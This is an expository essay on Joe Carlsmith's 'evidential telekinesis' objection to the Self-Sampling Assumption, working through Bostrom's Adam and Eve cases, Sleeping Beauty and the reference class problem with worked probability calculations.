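# Joe Carlsmith's telekinesis objection to the Self-Sampling Assumption

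## The two rules and the coin toss that divides them

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should draw conclusions about the world from your own circumstances by reasoning as if you were a random member of some group of observers. In *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that, in the right setting, someone who follows this rule and resolves to create a trillion people unless a rolling boulder swerves should then expect it to swerve, even though the resolution cannot affect the boulder. He also objects that nobody has managed to define the group, called the "reference class", without arbitrariness.

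SSA belongs to anthropic reasoning, which deals with uncertainty about who, where or when you are, as well as uncertainty about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) quotes an example from David Lewis that separates these two kinds of uncertainty. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Each lacks information about himself that no further fact about the world could supply. Philosophers call such information indexical.

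The hard cases arise when people are unsure both who they are and how many observers exist. SSA is one prominent rule for such cases. Its main rival is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which you favour worlds in proportion to how many observers in them share your evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) coined the name SIA, argued for SSA, and set out small test cases that Carlsmith later enlarged, in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. New work still tends to start from these two rules. For example, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, introduce both rules and the reference class problem before proposing their own method for estimating how common life is in the universe.

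Carlsmith first made his case in "SIA > SSA", a four-part series of posts published in 2021 on his blog, Hands and Cities. The second part, "Telekinesis, reference classes, and other scandals", contains most of the attack on SSA. The last, *SIA > SSA, part 4* (Carlsmith, 2021), defends SIA against its best-known counterexample. The posts are informal and often joking. He made the case more carefully in the first chapter of the doctoral thesis he submitted at Oxford in late 2022, and the definitions and formulas below come from that chapter. In both versions, he finds neither rule especially attractive and grants that SIA has bad consequences, but argues that SSA's are worse.

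### What the rules count

Your *epistemic situation* is all the evidence you have at a given time, including your experiences and apparent memories. A molecule-for-molecule copy of you would share it. You could also be in the same epistemic situation twice, if someone gave you the experience of drinking tea, wiped your memory and then gave you exactly the same experience again. For this reason Carlsmith has both rules count *observer-moments*, meaning observers at a time, rather than whole persons. Ten minutes of an observer's life contain ten times as many observer-moments as one minute does, and only such ratios enter the calculations, so we don't need to specify how long a moment lasts. In the coin tosses below, each person counts once, so we can simply count people.

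The *prior* is the probability you give each possible world before applying either rule. For a fair coin, it is one half each for heads and tails. In messier cases, it comes from ordinary evidence, such as what astronomers have learned about the size of the universe. On Carlsmith's preferred reading, the prior already reflects the fact that *somebody* is in your epistemic situation, but not yet the fact that *you* are. The two rules differ over what to do with that extra fact.

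SSA treats you as a random member of a set of observers called the *reference class*. This set can include people you know you are not. There is a large, separate dispute about which observers belong in it. For the coin tosses, Carlsmith includes everyone in the story except God.

For each world, n is the number of observer-moments in your epistemic situation, and r is the number in your reference class. The prior of a world W is pr(W), and its probability after you apply the rule is P(W). The sums run over every world V you take to be possible.

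SIA: P(W) = pr(W) × n(W) ÷ Σ [pr(V) × n(V)]

SSA: P(W) = pr(W) × n(W)/r(W) ÷ Σ [pr(V) × n(V)/r(V)]

Under SIA, you multiply each world's prior by the *number* of observers who share your evidence, while under SSA you multiply it by the *fraction* of the reference class that shares your evidence. With either rule, you then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and divide each world's probability equally among the people in it who might be you. For example, if God has put ten exact copies of you in ten numbered rooms and you cannot see the numbers, you should give each room 10%. Philosophers contest this principle of equal division too, but both rules use it, so it does not bear on the choice between them.

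Bostrom words SIA slightly differently, as an extra premise for SSA: given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. The result is the same, because adding the premise multiplies each prior by r and SSA then multiplies it by n/r, which leaves n. Carlsmith prefers to start from n directly, because his version doesn't use a reference class.

Bostrom's simplest example in support of SSA is a dungeon of one hundred cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of the cell should be 90% confident that it is blue, because if every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win. It makes no difference how the prisoners got there; they might have drawn lots or lived in those cells since birth. So the "random member" in SSA does not require that anyone held a lottery. Brewer and colleagues compare it to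 a game show with a prize behind one of three doors, where you can give each door a one-third chance without supposing that the producers chose at random.

SIA gives the same answer in the dungeon case, where the number of prisoners is fixed. Carlsmith offers two fanciful pictures to show how the rules differ when the number varies. In the picture for SIA, God draws people out of a hat of possible people who share your evidence, so the more draws he makes, the better your chance of existing. In the picture for SSA, God would have created you in any world that has someone in your epistemic situation, and then placed you at random in one of the positions in the reference class. Carlsmith is not satisfied with either picture and takes the formulas to define the rules.

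### Ten people in jackets

The rules agree on the first test case. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in white rooms whichever way it lands. On heads, one person gets a red jacket and nine get blue. On tails, all ten get red. You wake up in a white room and see that your jacket is red. How likely is heads?

Under SIA, heads gets a weight of ½ × 1 = 0.5, because one person in that world sees a red jacket, and tails gets ½ × 10 = 5. Heads therefore has a probability of 0.5/5.5, or 1/11. Under SSA, heads gets ½ × 1/10 = 0.05 and tails gets ½ × 10/10 = 0.5, so the probability of heads is again 1/11. Both worlds contain ten people, so dividing by r shrinks both weights equally and doesn't change the probabilities. The two rules can only disagree when the size of the reference class differs between worlds.

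Although the coin is fair, seeing that your jacket is red lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/11. Before you look, you could be any of twenty people, ten in each world, each with a probability of 1/20. Seeing red rules out the nine people in blue. The eleven remaining possibilities are equally likely, and only one of them is in the heads world.

Bostrom makes the same point without counting places, and his argument also applies to the jackets. A blue jacket would have proved that the coin landed heads. Since seeing blue would raise your confidence in heads, seeing red must lower it. Suppose you stayed at one half after seeing red. Before looking, you would have a 9/20 chance of seeing blue and becoming certain of heads, and an 11/20 chance of seeing red and staying at one half. Your average future confidence in heads would be 29/40, or 72.5%, which is incoherent with your present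 confidence of 50%.

The fairness of the coin doesn't settle the matter either. Under the usual principle linking belief to *objective chance* (the physical probability of an event, such as one half for a fair coin not yet tossed), you match your confidence to the chance unless you have other relevant information, which here includes the colour of your jacket. A few philosophers still answer one half. Carlsmith lists Halpern, Meacham and, on some versions of the case, Neal, and counts this answer against their views. I think the twenty places make it hard to disagree with him.

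### A million people in blue

In the second test, which Carlsmith calls "God's extreme coin toss with jackets", the two worlds no longer have the same number of people. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person, in a red jacket. If it lands tails, he creates one person in a red jacket and a million more in blue.

Suppose first that you wake up with the lights off and cannot see what you are wearing. On heads, one person is in your epistemic situation, and on tails, 1,000,001 people are. Under SIA, the odds against heads are 1,000,001 to 1, so merely waking up makes you almost sure of tails. Everyone in each world shares your evidence, so under SSA the fraction n/r is 1 either way and the probability of heads stays at one half.

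Now suppose the lights are on and you see a red jacket. Each world contains exactly one person with that evidence, so under SIA heads and tails are equally likely. Under SSA you are almost sure of heads, because the people who share your evidence make up the whole reference class on heads and only 1/1,000,001 of it on tails.

| Probability of heads | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Lights off | 1/1,000,002 | 1/2 |
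| Lights on, red jacket | 1/2 | 1,000,001/1,000,002 |

Seeing a red jacket multiplies the odds on heads by 1,000,001 under both SIA and SSA. The rules differ in the odds they assign in the dark, before you have seen the jacket, because under SIA waking up at all is evidence that many people exist, and under SSA it isn't. Anyone who accepts that seeing red is worth a factor of a million has to accept near-certainty at some point. Under SIA, you are nearly certain of tails before you see the jacket, while under SSA, you become nearly certain of heads once you see that it's red.

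The two rules also disagree when the numbers are small. In Bostrom's original version, a machine called the incubator tosses a coin and creates either one man with a black beard or two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. In the dark, the probability that there is only one man is 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 once SIA is added. When the lights come on and you see that your beard is black, the probability rises to 2/3 under SSA and 1/2 with SIA added. Few people would find any of these four numbers outrageous. Carlsmith's version has the same structure, but with a million extra people instead of one.

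The Sleeping Beauty problem is the best-known problem similar to the dark room. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, altering her memory in between so that she cannot tell the awakenings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

SIA gives one third, because tails contains two observer-moments with her evidence and heads contains one. SSA gives one half, if the reference class consists of her awakenings in the experiment. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, a 2024 paper on the mathematics of such cases, also pairs SSA with the so-called "halfers" and SIA with the "thirders". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Elga's 2000 paper on the puzzle did much to prompt a wave of new proposals for revising self-locating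 beliefs. The standard Bayesian rule never lowers a probability of 1, so it cannot handle beliefs that can become false as time passes, such as "it is not yet noon".

Most of the famous cases in this literature repeat one of the verdicts in the table in a different setting. The standard counterexample to SIA, in which a philosopher settles a question of cosmology by counting observers, repeats the dark room verdict. Carlsmith groups the doomsday argument and Bostrom's Adam and Eve cases with the lit room, and his own boulder case belongs with them. In each of these you know which observer you are, and under SSA this makes you almost certain that a large number of other people do not exist and never will.

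## How SSA leads to expecting a boulder to swerve

Carlsmith's boulder case is based on Bostrom's thought experiments about Adam and Eve, which he first published in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001) and returned to in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002). In all of them, the reference class contains every intelligent observer who will ever live, and the reasoner knows they are one of the first. Everyone still to come is an *outsider*, a member of the reference class whom the reasoner knows to be someone else.

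### Adam's deer and Joe's clones

In the Lazy Adam case, Adam and Eve are the only people so far, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve, who have a foolproof way of conceiving, firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. On ordinary evidence, the probability that one will pass that morning is 1 in 10,000.

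Suppose having a child would bring the total number of people to two billion. If a deer comes, Adam is one of only two people who will ever live, so under SSA this outcome gets a weight of 1/10,000 × 1/2. If no deer comes, he is one of two billion, and that outcome gets 9,999/10,000 × 1/2,000,000,000. The first weight is about 100,000 times the second, so Adam should be almost certain that a deer will come.

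Adam can also do this again the next day, as long as he intends to have more descendants. A deer appearing on each of ten mornings has a prior probability of 1 in 10^40, so Bostrom calculates that Adam would need to intend to have about 10^40 descendants for this to be more likely than not.

The same arithmetic applies in the other cases. In Serpent's Advice, a serpent tells Eve not to worry about getting pregnant if she sleeps with Adam, because a pregnancy would make the couple two people among billions, so SSA puts the risk below one in a billion. In UN++, a world government facing a series of gamma ray bursts, each 90% likely, resolves to build enough space colonies to multiply the human population if any burst occurs. It can then be confident that none will. In Eve's Card Trick, Adam shuffles a deck, and the couple resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. They can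 then be almost certain that it is, even though the card was in place before they thought of the plan.

In Quantum Joe, Joe is alone in the cosmos so far. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a known physical chance of 10%, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. Under SSA, zero gets a weight of 0.1 × 1 and the other digits together get 0.9 × 1/10,001, or about 0.00009, so Joe should be about 99.9% sure of a zero.

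### A coin that God has not yet tossed

Carlsmith has a simpler case of this kind, the "red-jacketed high-roller". You wake up in a red jacket, and God tells you that you are the only person he has created. He is about to toss a fair coin. On heads he will create nobody else, and on tails he will create a million people in blue jackets. Under SSA the probability of heads is 1,000,001/1,000,002, the same as in the lit room, even though God hasn't tossed the coin yet.

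Carlsmith's wording, both in 2021 and in the thesis, mixes up the two outcomes. He says that heads leads to the million people and that SSA makes you almost certain of heads, but in that setup SSA would make you almost certain of tails. The version above swaps the outcomes, which doesn't affect the argument.

The slip may come from the source of the case, Bostrom's *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2006). There, Sleeping Beauty learns that it is Monday and can then bet on ten tosses of a fair coin. Ten heads win her $1,000 and end the experiment. Anything else costs her $100,000 and leads to a million more days of waking without her memory. The paragraph introducing the bet wrongly attaches the extra days to ten heads, though the bet itself is stated correctly. Ten heads have a prior of less than one in a thousand. But someone who gives heads one half on waking, and then updates in the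 standard way on learning that it is Monday, becomes 99.8% confident of ten heads. The bet then has an expected value of $798, but Bostrom thinks it would be crazy to take it.

David Lewis accepted a mild form of this result. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, he held that Beauty should give heads one half when she wakes and two thirds once she learns that it is Monday. SSA also gives two thirds if the reference class is her awakenings, because heads gets ½ × 1 and tails gets ½ × ½, a ratio of two to one. Lewis and his opponent Adam Elga agreed that it makes no difference whether the coin is tossed before Monday or on Monday evening. Lewis therefore accepted being two-thirds confident that a fair coin that had not yet been tossed would land heads. If tails led to a million extra awakenings instead of one, the same reasoning would give the high-roller's figure of 1,000,001/1,000,002.

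### Saving the puppy

In "Save the puppy", Carlsmith replaces the coin with a boulder and lets you make the existence of other people depend on what it does. You wake up in a red jacket, alone in the world except for a puppy. A boulder is rolling towards the puppy, and you can't reach it, but you have a button that will create a trillion people in blue jackets. So you firmly commit to pressing the button if the boulder doesn't swerve, and to leaving it alone if the boulder does.

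Carlsmith says only that a swerve is very improbable, so we can use one in a million as an illustration. We can also take the reference class to be people. If the boulder swerves, you are the only person there will ever be, and if it doesn't, you are one of about a trillion. In either world, exactly one person has your evidence.

- Under SSA, a swerve gets 0.000001 × 1 and a crushed puppy gets about 1 × 1/1,000,000,000,000. The odds are a million to one in favour of a swerve.
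- Under SIA, both outcomes keep their priors, because n is 1 in each. A swerve stays at one in a million.

If you had made no commitment, the population would have been the same whatever the boulder did, and SSA would also have given a swerve a probability of one in a million. Your commitment alone has changed the odds of a swerve from a million to one against to a million to one in favour. Carlsmith calls trying to make the boulder swerve in this way "evidential telekinesis".

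The result depends heavily on how firmly you intend to press the button. Suppose there is a 1% chance that you fail to press it after the puppy dies. The same formula now applies to three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Prior | People in total | SSA weight | Probability under SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boulder swerves | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| It crushes the puppy and you press | about 0.99 | about a trillion | about 0.000000000001 | about 1 in 10 billion |
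| It crushes the puppy and you don't press | about 0.01 | 1 | about 0.01 | about 99.99% |

You should now expect the boulder to crush the puppy and yourself to break your commitment. SSA greatly lowers the probability of the one outcome that produces a trillion outsiders, and the other two outcomes share the rest in proportion to their priors. A lapse of will has a prior ten thousand times higher than a swerve, so it gets nearly all of that probability. To expect the boulder to swerve, you have to think a swerve is more likely than a failure of your resolve, the button, or whatever the button is wired to.

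Bostrom discusses a similar worry in a note to his chapter on paradoxes. He asks how Adam could ever be certain enough of his circumstances to expect the deer to appear, and he reports Milan Ćirković's suggestion that such "coherence gaps" make the cases somewhat less troubling. Bostrom suspects that realistic numbers would only make the weirdness harder to see, since the shifts in probability would be smaller but still there. One could also imagine people who had spent years checking every precondition.

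The table supports both of them. You no longer expect the boulder to swerve, as Ćirković's point would suggest. But you still think a swerve is a hundred times more likely than you did before making the commitment, and you are nearly certain that you will fail to do something you had been 99% sure of doing. That second belief looks no better founded than the first.

SSA also has an odd implication before you make the commitment. Suppose you are still undecided, ordinary evidence makes you as likely to commit as not, and the commitment would be completely firm if you made it. Under SSA you should be almost certain that you won't make it, because making it leads either to a swerve or to a trillion outsiders. The probability that you will is about one in a million, roughly the same as the prior for a swerve. Bostrom draws this conclusion about UN++: anyone who accepts SSA should think it astronomically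 unlikely that humanity will ever carry out such a plan. SSA therefore implies that the telekinesis case is unlikely to arise in real life, but someone who has already made the commitment should still expect the boulder to swerve.

### Rational but mistaken

Bostrom uses these cases to show that SSA has counterintuitive consequences, which he takes as a reason to move to a more general theory. But he also argues that the worst of these consequences are only apparent. His first reply is that Adam would be rational to expect a deer, but would almost certainly be wrong. An onlooker outside the reference class who knew everything Adam knows about the world, but wasn't Adam, would give the deer a probability of 1 in 10,000. They disagree because Adam has extra indexical information, that he himself is one of the first two people. We can agree with the onlooker because we know that many people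 were born after Adam. Adam can't reason this way because he doesn't know that we will exist, and if he did, he would know that no deer was coming.

SSA implies that Adam should expect deer to turn up on the mornings when he wants them, though not that they actually would. Carlsmith finds it unacceptable that Adam should expect this. In the puppy case, he asks what you should *expect*, and you are in Adam's position, with no later generations to consult.

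Bostrom adds that any method of probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. In his dungeon case, the ten prisoners in red cells lose their bets by following SSA, but they are simply unlucky. He concedes that the comparison with Adam is less straightforward, and it seems to fail in the boulder case. In the dungeon, a hundred people apply the same rule to the same evidence and ninety of them are right. In the boulder case, only the first person makes a forecast, because the trillion people in blue jackets already know that the boulder didn't swerve. If a million people made this forecast, each alone in a separate universe, about 999,999 of them would see the puppy die, so nearly everyone who relied on SSA would be wrong. A defender of SSA can object that this count assumes the ordinary probability of a swerve, but that is the prior the defender started from.

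Bostrom's second reply is that Adam's intention would indicate a deer without causing one, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. This answers the charge that Adam must believe he has magical powers. But the comparison makes Adam's inference look somewhat more reasonable than it is. A barometer indicates rain because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the weather. Nothing connects Adam's plans with the health of the local deer, and the only reason to treat one as a sign of the other is the number of people who would exist if he formed the plan and no deer appeared.

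The third reply concerns what would have happened if Adam had formed the intention. On Lewis's theory of such conditionals, we look for the possible world most like ours, in its laws and in its history up to that morning, in which Adam forms the intention. In that world the deer are where they would have been anyway, and none limps past the cave. So it is false that a deer would have come. The same reasoning blocks the argument that we already have paranormal powers because we could, with enough effort, set up UN++. A high probability of C given that we do A doesn't mean that C would have happened if we had done A. Carlsmith can accept all of this, because his objection concerns the conditional probability, which Bostrom agrees SSA makes high.

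### Who would pay for the button

Whether that probability should affect what you *do* depends on your theory of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act you would most like to learn you had done, while under causal decision theory you should choose the one with the best effects.

Suppose someone offers you access to the button for $100. Under SSA and evidential decision theory, you reason that if you pay, you will make the commitment and the puppy will very probably live, and that if you don't pay, it will very probably die. So you pay if the puppy is worth more than $100 to you. A causal decision theorist who accepts SSA agrees with those probabilities but keeps the money, because buying access to the button has no influence on whether the boulder swerves. Carlsmith describes the purchase, from this point of view, as "a method of managing the news".

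Bostrom had found a similar split between decision theories over UN++. Non-causal theories recommend the population plan if the gamma ray bursts are bad enough, and causal theories normally reject it. But on some accounts of causation, a long enough run of coincidences between the plan and the absence of bursts would count as causation. The government would then have to guess whether it could prevent the bursts, and its best evidence would be its own decision. It should therefore adopt the plan if it expected to, and otherwise not.

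A causal decision theorist would therefore keep the $100. But one who had already made the commitment, for whatever reason, should still be confident under SSA that the boulder will swerve.

Carlsmith's objection is awkward for him because he thinks you can sometimes exert a kind of control over things you don't cause. He addressed this in the 2021 version. If a nearly infallible predictor had put a force field around the puppy if and only if it foresaw that you would press a button, he would tell you to press. The predictor has studied you and acted on what it found, so your choice is evidence about whether the force field is there. The boulder has no such connection with your commitment. Carlsmith objects that the commitment wouldn't make the boulder swerve, and that believing it would is more presumptuous than using anthropic reasoning to settle a question in cosmology.

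### Overriding a known chance

The high-roller and Quantum Joe raise a separate problem, since they involve known objective chances. Lewis's "Principal Principle" links belief to chance, with an exception for people who have "inadmissible" information, such as a report from a time traveller who has seen the result. Bostrom argues that Joe's knowledge of his own place in history is inadmissible too, because chances summarise objective facts about the world and leave out facts about who you are. Knowing who you are can therefore sometimes give you information that the chances don't include. Joe can then believe without contradiction that zero has a 10% chance and that it will almost certainly come up.

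This makes SSA consistent with the Principal Principle, but it gives no independent reason to think that Joe's information is relevant. Bostrom more or less grants this in his later paper on Sleeping Beauty. He writes that our intuitions about what is admissible are no more secure than our intuitions about the coin, so we have to solve the puzzle first and use the solution to decide what counts as admissible.

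In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) doubts that anyone can justify the exception. Everyone agrees that Beauty should follow the chance on Sunday, when she knows exactly who she is and what day it is, and she knows this again after learning that it is Monday. Thomas proposes a version of the Principal Principle that applies whenever your evidence picks out no more than one person and time in each possible world. Under this version, Beauty should give heads a probability of one half on Sunday, and one half again after learning that it is Monday.

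Thomas can also derive Sleeping Beauty's answer on first waking, when she doesn't know the day and the principle doesn't apply directly. She has three possibilities to consider: heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday. Since learning that it is Monday would leave her at one half, the first two must be equally likely. If she learned instead that it was either heads on Monday or tails on Tuesday, there would again be only one possible time in each world, so the first and third must also be equally likely. Heads therefore gets one third, which is SIA's answer, but Thomas reaches it without assuming SIA. Joe also knows exactly who and when he is, so on this principle he should assign 10% to zero. The high-roller should assign one half to heads, and anyone who knows the chance of a swerve should expect the boulder to hit the puppy.

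A defender of SSA can reject Thomas's principle, but must then explain why identical chances should be treated differently depending on how many people they affect. Northcott illustrates the difficulty in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*. Astronomers find two asteroids, one heading for Earth and one for Mars, each with a 50% probability of hitting. A hit on Earth would end humanity, while a hit on Mars would make almost no difference to people. Someone who reasons about humanity's future as a random human has to revise the probability for Earth but not the one for Mars, although the physical evidence is the same for both. Northcott then replaces the asteroid with a single quantum event and concludes that such a person must "believe in miracles".

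By the SSA formula, this reasoning makes a hit on Earth more likely, not less likely as Northcott thinks, because an early end means fewer people. With Northcott's figures of 60 billion humans so far and 10 trillion if we survive, you would be more than 99% sure of a hit. The objection still holds after this correction, since the answer is far from 50%.

The philosopher John Leslie, a leading defender of the doomsday argument, gave a different reply. According to Bostrom, Leslie denied that Eve should dismiss the risk of pregnancy, arguing that SSA works smoothly only if the future is already determined, or as good as determined, and that ours isn't. That might help with Joe's quantum device, though Northcott points out that Leslie still allows some shift in probability in an undetermined world. It helps much less with a boulder, whose path over the next few seconds is about as determined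 as any future event, and not at all with Eve's Card Trick, where the card is already on top of the deck. Bostrom rejects the appeal to indeterminism and adds that we can still judge SSA by what it would imply if we knew the world was deterministic.

Even after these defences, Bostrom calls the advice to Eve, Adam and Joe "deeply counterintuitive". He allows that anyone who can live with it may keep using SSA with all observers in the reference class. He could not live with it himself, and looked for a narrower reference class that would exclude the outsiders.

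## Whether reference classes can be defined or redrawn

The narrowest class Bostrom could have chosen, which Carlsmith calls the "minimal" reference class, contains only the observer-moments that share your evidence. It leaves out every outsider, so the deer, the card and the boulder all return to their ordinary probabilities. It also has an obvious rationale, since the people who share your evidence are the only people you might be.

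The minimal reference class leaves out too much. It makes the fraction in the SSA formula 1 in every world where anyone has your evidence, so nothing you see can favour one such world over another. In the coin toss with ten people in jackets, seeing red would leave your credence in heads at 1/2 instead of lowering it to 1/11.

Bostrom rejects the minimal class because it would prevent our measurements from favouring some cosmological theories over their rivals. In *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he considers universes so large that every possible observation is made by somebody, if only because a few "freak observers" are deluded. Suppose that on one theory most observers measure what we measure and a few freaks measure something else, while on a rival theory the proportions are reversed. Our measurement should favour the first theory, but with the minimal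 class it can't, because both universes contain someone with our evidence.

Bostrom also gives a small version, Blackbeards and Whitebeards. Under two equally probable theories, there are three rooms with one person in each. Two of the three people have black beards under the first theory, and only one does under the second. If you have a black beard, you should lean towards the first theory, and a class containing all three people gives it a probability of 2/3. The minimal class leaves it at 1/2, which Bostrom calls simply wrong. SSA therefore requires a class that includes some people you know you are not.

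### Nine chimpanzees

If the reference class includes observers whose evidence differs from yours, someone has to decide how far it extends. Carlsmith uses another coin toss to show what depends on that decision. On heads, God creates one human in a white room and nine chimpanzees in the jungle. On tails, he creates ten humans in white rooms. You wake up as a human in a white room.

If chimpanzees count as members of the reference class, one of its ten members has your evidence on heads, and all ten do on tails. Heads then gets ½ × 1/10 and tails gets ½ × 10/10, so the probability of heads is 1/11. If chimpanzees don't count, everyone in the class has your evidence on either outcome, and the probability of heads is 1/2. Under SIA it is 1/11 in both cases, because only the number of humans in white rooms matters.

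The number of chimpanzees also matters if they are in the reference class. With 98 of them in the jungle instead of nine, your confidence in heads would fall to 1/100, though nothing about the coin or the white rooms has changed. Confidence can also jump when the number stays at nine but the animals vary. In a series of creatures running from chimpanzees to humans who live in the jungle, each slightly different from the last, a class with a sharp edge would make your confidence in heads change from 1/2 to 1/11 between two neighbours. The blog post *Disproving The Self-Sampling Assumption Using Horrifying Human Lobster Combos* argues that this kind of sensitivity to small changes is a bigger problem for SSA than the arbitrariness of the class.

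### Where to draw the line

Carlsmith asks what could make one reference class the right one. He imagines that his own consists of himself, Winston Churchill, the 47 pigs who acted in the film *Babe*, five distant aliens and a king of France who never existed. This class is obviously arbitrary, but we can't rule it out for that reason unless we have one that isn't arbitrary.

The reference class could be humans, which most people think of first,, the genus *Homo*, all primates, all minds of roughly human intelligence, or everyone with roughly your values. Carlsmith knows of no reason to prefer one of these classes, and doubts that there could be a reason until someone explains what reference classes are.

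Metaphysics might supply a reason to define the reference class as everything you could have been. Perhaps you could not have been a pig or an electron, because being human, or at least being an observer, is part of your essence. Carlsmith notes that Bostrom seems keen to avoid this kind of talk. Oddly, it could also make your forecast of whether humanity has a long future depend on whether your essence allows you to have been a brain emulation (a computer copy of a brain).

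Carlsmith thinks SSA is most attractive with the "maximal" reference class, which contains all observer-moments, mainly because this class is less arbitrary than any between it and the minimal class. But he asks why it should include only observers, and not also rocks, galaxies, or the natural numbers. You know you aren't a rock, but the class is meant to include things you know you aren't, such as most of the people in it.

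A defender could fairly answer that the rule concerns what an observer should believe, and a rock has no evidence to reason from. This gives some reason to limit the reference class to observers, but it doesn't settle whether an ant is an observer. Using the maximal class also brings back the full problem posed by the boulder, deer and high-roller cases.

### Are reference classes like priors?

Bostrom suspects that there is no single correct reference class. He compares choosing one to choosing a prior. Most Bayesians accept that reasonable people can have different priors even after ideal reflection, although some priors are indefensible. He asks why beliefs about who you are should leave less room for disagreement than beliefs about the world.

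He does set limits on the class. It must be wider than the minimal one, for the sake of cosmology, and anyone who rejects the advice to Adam and Eve must also make it narrower than the maximal one. Within these limits, arbitrary or irrelevant differences shouldn't put two observer-moments in separate classes, though he admits that "relevant" may have no exact definition. In the next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he adds that an application of the theory is generally more rigorous the less it assumes about the reference class. A conclusion that holds for almost any reasonable class would then be like one that strong evidence supports for almost any reasonable prior.

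Carlsmith grants that this helps. It puts reference classes in "somewhat more respectable company", and one can hope that most choices of class will preserve trust in our scientific observations without supporting telekinesis. He still considers a second mysterious subjective element a serious drawback, especially when nobody can say what it represents. A prior at least clearly represents how likely you take each world to be.

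The comparison is also less helpful in the cases that matter here. Two people can agree about the coin, the rooms and the chimpanzees, start from the same prior, and still reach odds that differ by a factor of ten. Ordinary evidence about the coin could soon outweigh that difference. In the boulder case, the choice of reference class changes the odds by a factor of a trillion, and very little evidence is strong enough to outweigh that.

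### Changing the class when the lights come on

Bostrom uses the freedom he has claimed to avoid his own paradoxes. He returns to the incubator thought experiment, in which the incubator creates a man with a black beard and possibly a second with a white beard. In this version, each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, and each of those hours counts as one observer-moment.

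Suppose first that all the observer-moments belong to one class. If there is one man, the class has two members, and one of them knows that it has a black beard. If there are two men, the class has four members, and again only one knows this. A man who sees a black beard should therefore be two-thirds confident that he is alone, as before. The same reasoning, with larger numbers, leads Adam to expect the deer.

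Bostrom now divides the reference class. The observer-moments in the dark form one class, the one that knows its beard is black forms another, and the one that knows its beard is white forms a third. In the dark, the probability that there is only one man is still 1/2. When the lights come on and a man sees that his beard is black, he is the only member of his new class in either world, so the probability remains 1/2. Bostrom thinks this division is "not entirely arbitrary", because the classes differ in what their members know about the question they are trying to answer.

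One objection is that a man in the dark already accepts that if his beard is black, he is probably alone, so he should apply that conditional belief when he learns that it is black. Bostrom replies that the man also loses indexical information when he learns his beard colour, because he can no longer truly think "this observer-moment is ignorant of its beard colour". And when he thinks "this observer-moment has a black beard", "this" refers to a different moment than it did before. If the change in indexical information matters, the old conditional belief need not carry over.

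Bostrom says that this makes different classes permissible, not compulsory. People who can't accept the strange results of the maximal class then have a reason to use different classes.

Carlsmith answers that we lose indexical information all the time. When the clock moves from 7:00 to 7:01, you can no longer truly think "it is 7:00", but nobody thinks this lets you ignore what you have just learned about something else. Seeing a red jacket in the lit room rules out a million places you might have been if the coin landed tails, and none if it landed heads, so it should change how confident you are about how the coin landed.

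Ignoring it leads to the same incoherence that Bostrom himself identified in people who stay at one half in the ten-person case. Your confidence in heads would be one half in the dark but would average about one quarter after the lights come on.

Bostrom's reply also leaves a step unsupported. The lost information bears on the coin only because it determines which reference class you use, and he adopts that link as a hypothesis. This is enough to show that his position is consistent, but it gives no reason to change classes apart from the wish to avoid Adam's deer. Carlsmith similarly objects that the only motivation for the move is to avoid cases you might not like.

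### A million people either way

Carlsmith also argues that the move fails on Bostrom's own terms. In the example, God tosses a fair coin and creates a million people whichever way it lands. If it lands heads, they all get red jackets, and if it lands tails, one gets a red jacket and the other 999,999 get blue ones. The lights are on, and you can see that your jacket is red.

You were certain to have a red jacket if the coin landed heads, and had a one-in-a-million chance of one if it landed tails, so you should be nearly sure of heads. But if your reference class contains only people who know that their jackets are red, then everyone in it shares your evidence on either outcome, and your credence in heads stays at one half. The table compares this case with the original lit room.

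| Probability of heads after seeing red | SSA, everyone in the class | SSA, only people who know they wear red | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: 1 red. Tails: 1 red, 1,000,000 blue | 1,000,001/1,000,002 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads: 1,000,000 red. Tails: 1 red, 999,999 blue | 1,000,000/1,000,001 | 1/2 | 1,000,000/1,000,001 |

Bostrom wants one half in the top row and near-certainty in the bottom row, but neither reference class gives him both. SIA does, but he rejects it because of what it implies in the dark. He could use the narrow class in the top row and the wide one in the bottom row, and his treatment of the incubator and of Blackbeards seems to require something like this. Carlsmith doubts that Bostrom can mean this, since the two cases are "basically the same".

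Bostrom comes closest to a principle that would separate the Adam case from Blackbeards and Whitebeards when he suggests an idea that might be worth exploring. The idea is to follow the rule that you expect to give the right answer for the largest fraction of the observer-moments applying it. People who already know the answer don't need the rule, so they might not count as applying it. Adam's descendants know that he had children, so they would drop out of his reference class. In Blackbeards and Whitebeards, nobody can tell which theory is true by looking at a beard, so all three people would stay in the class. The idea therefore gives the answers Bostrom wants in both examples.

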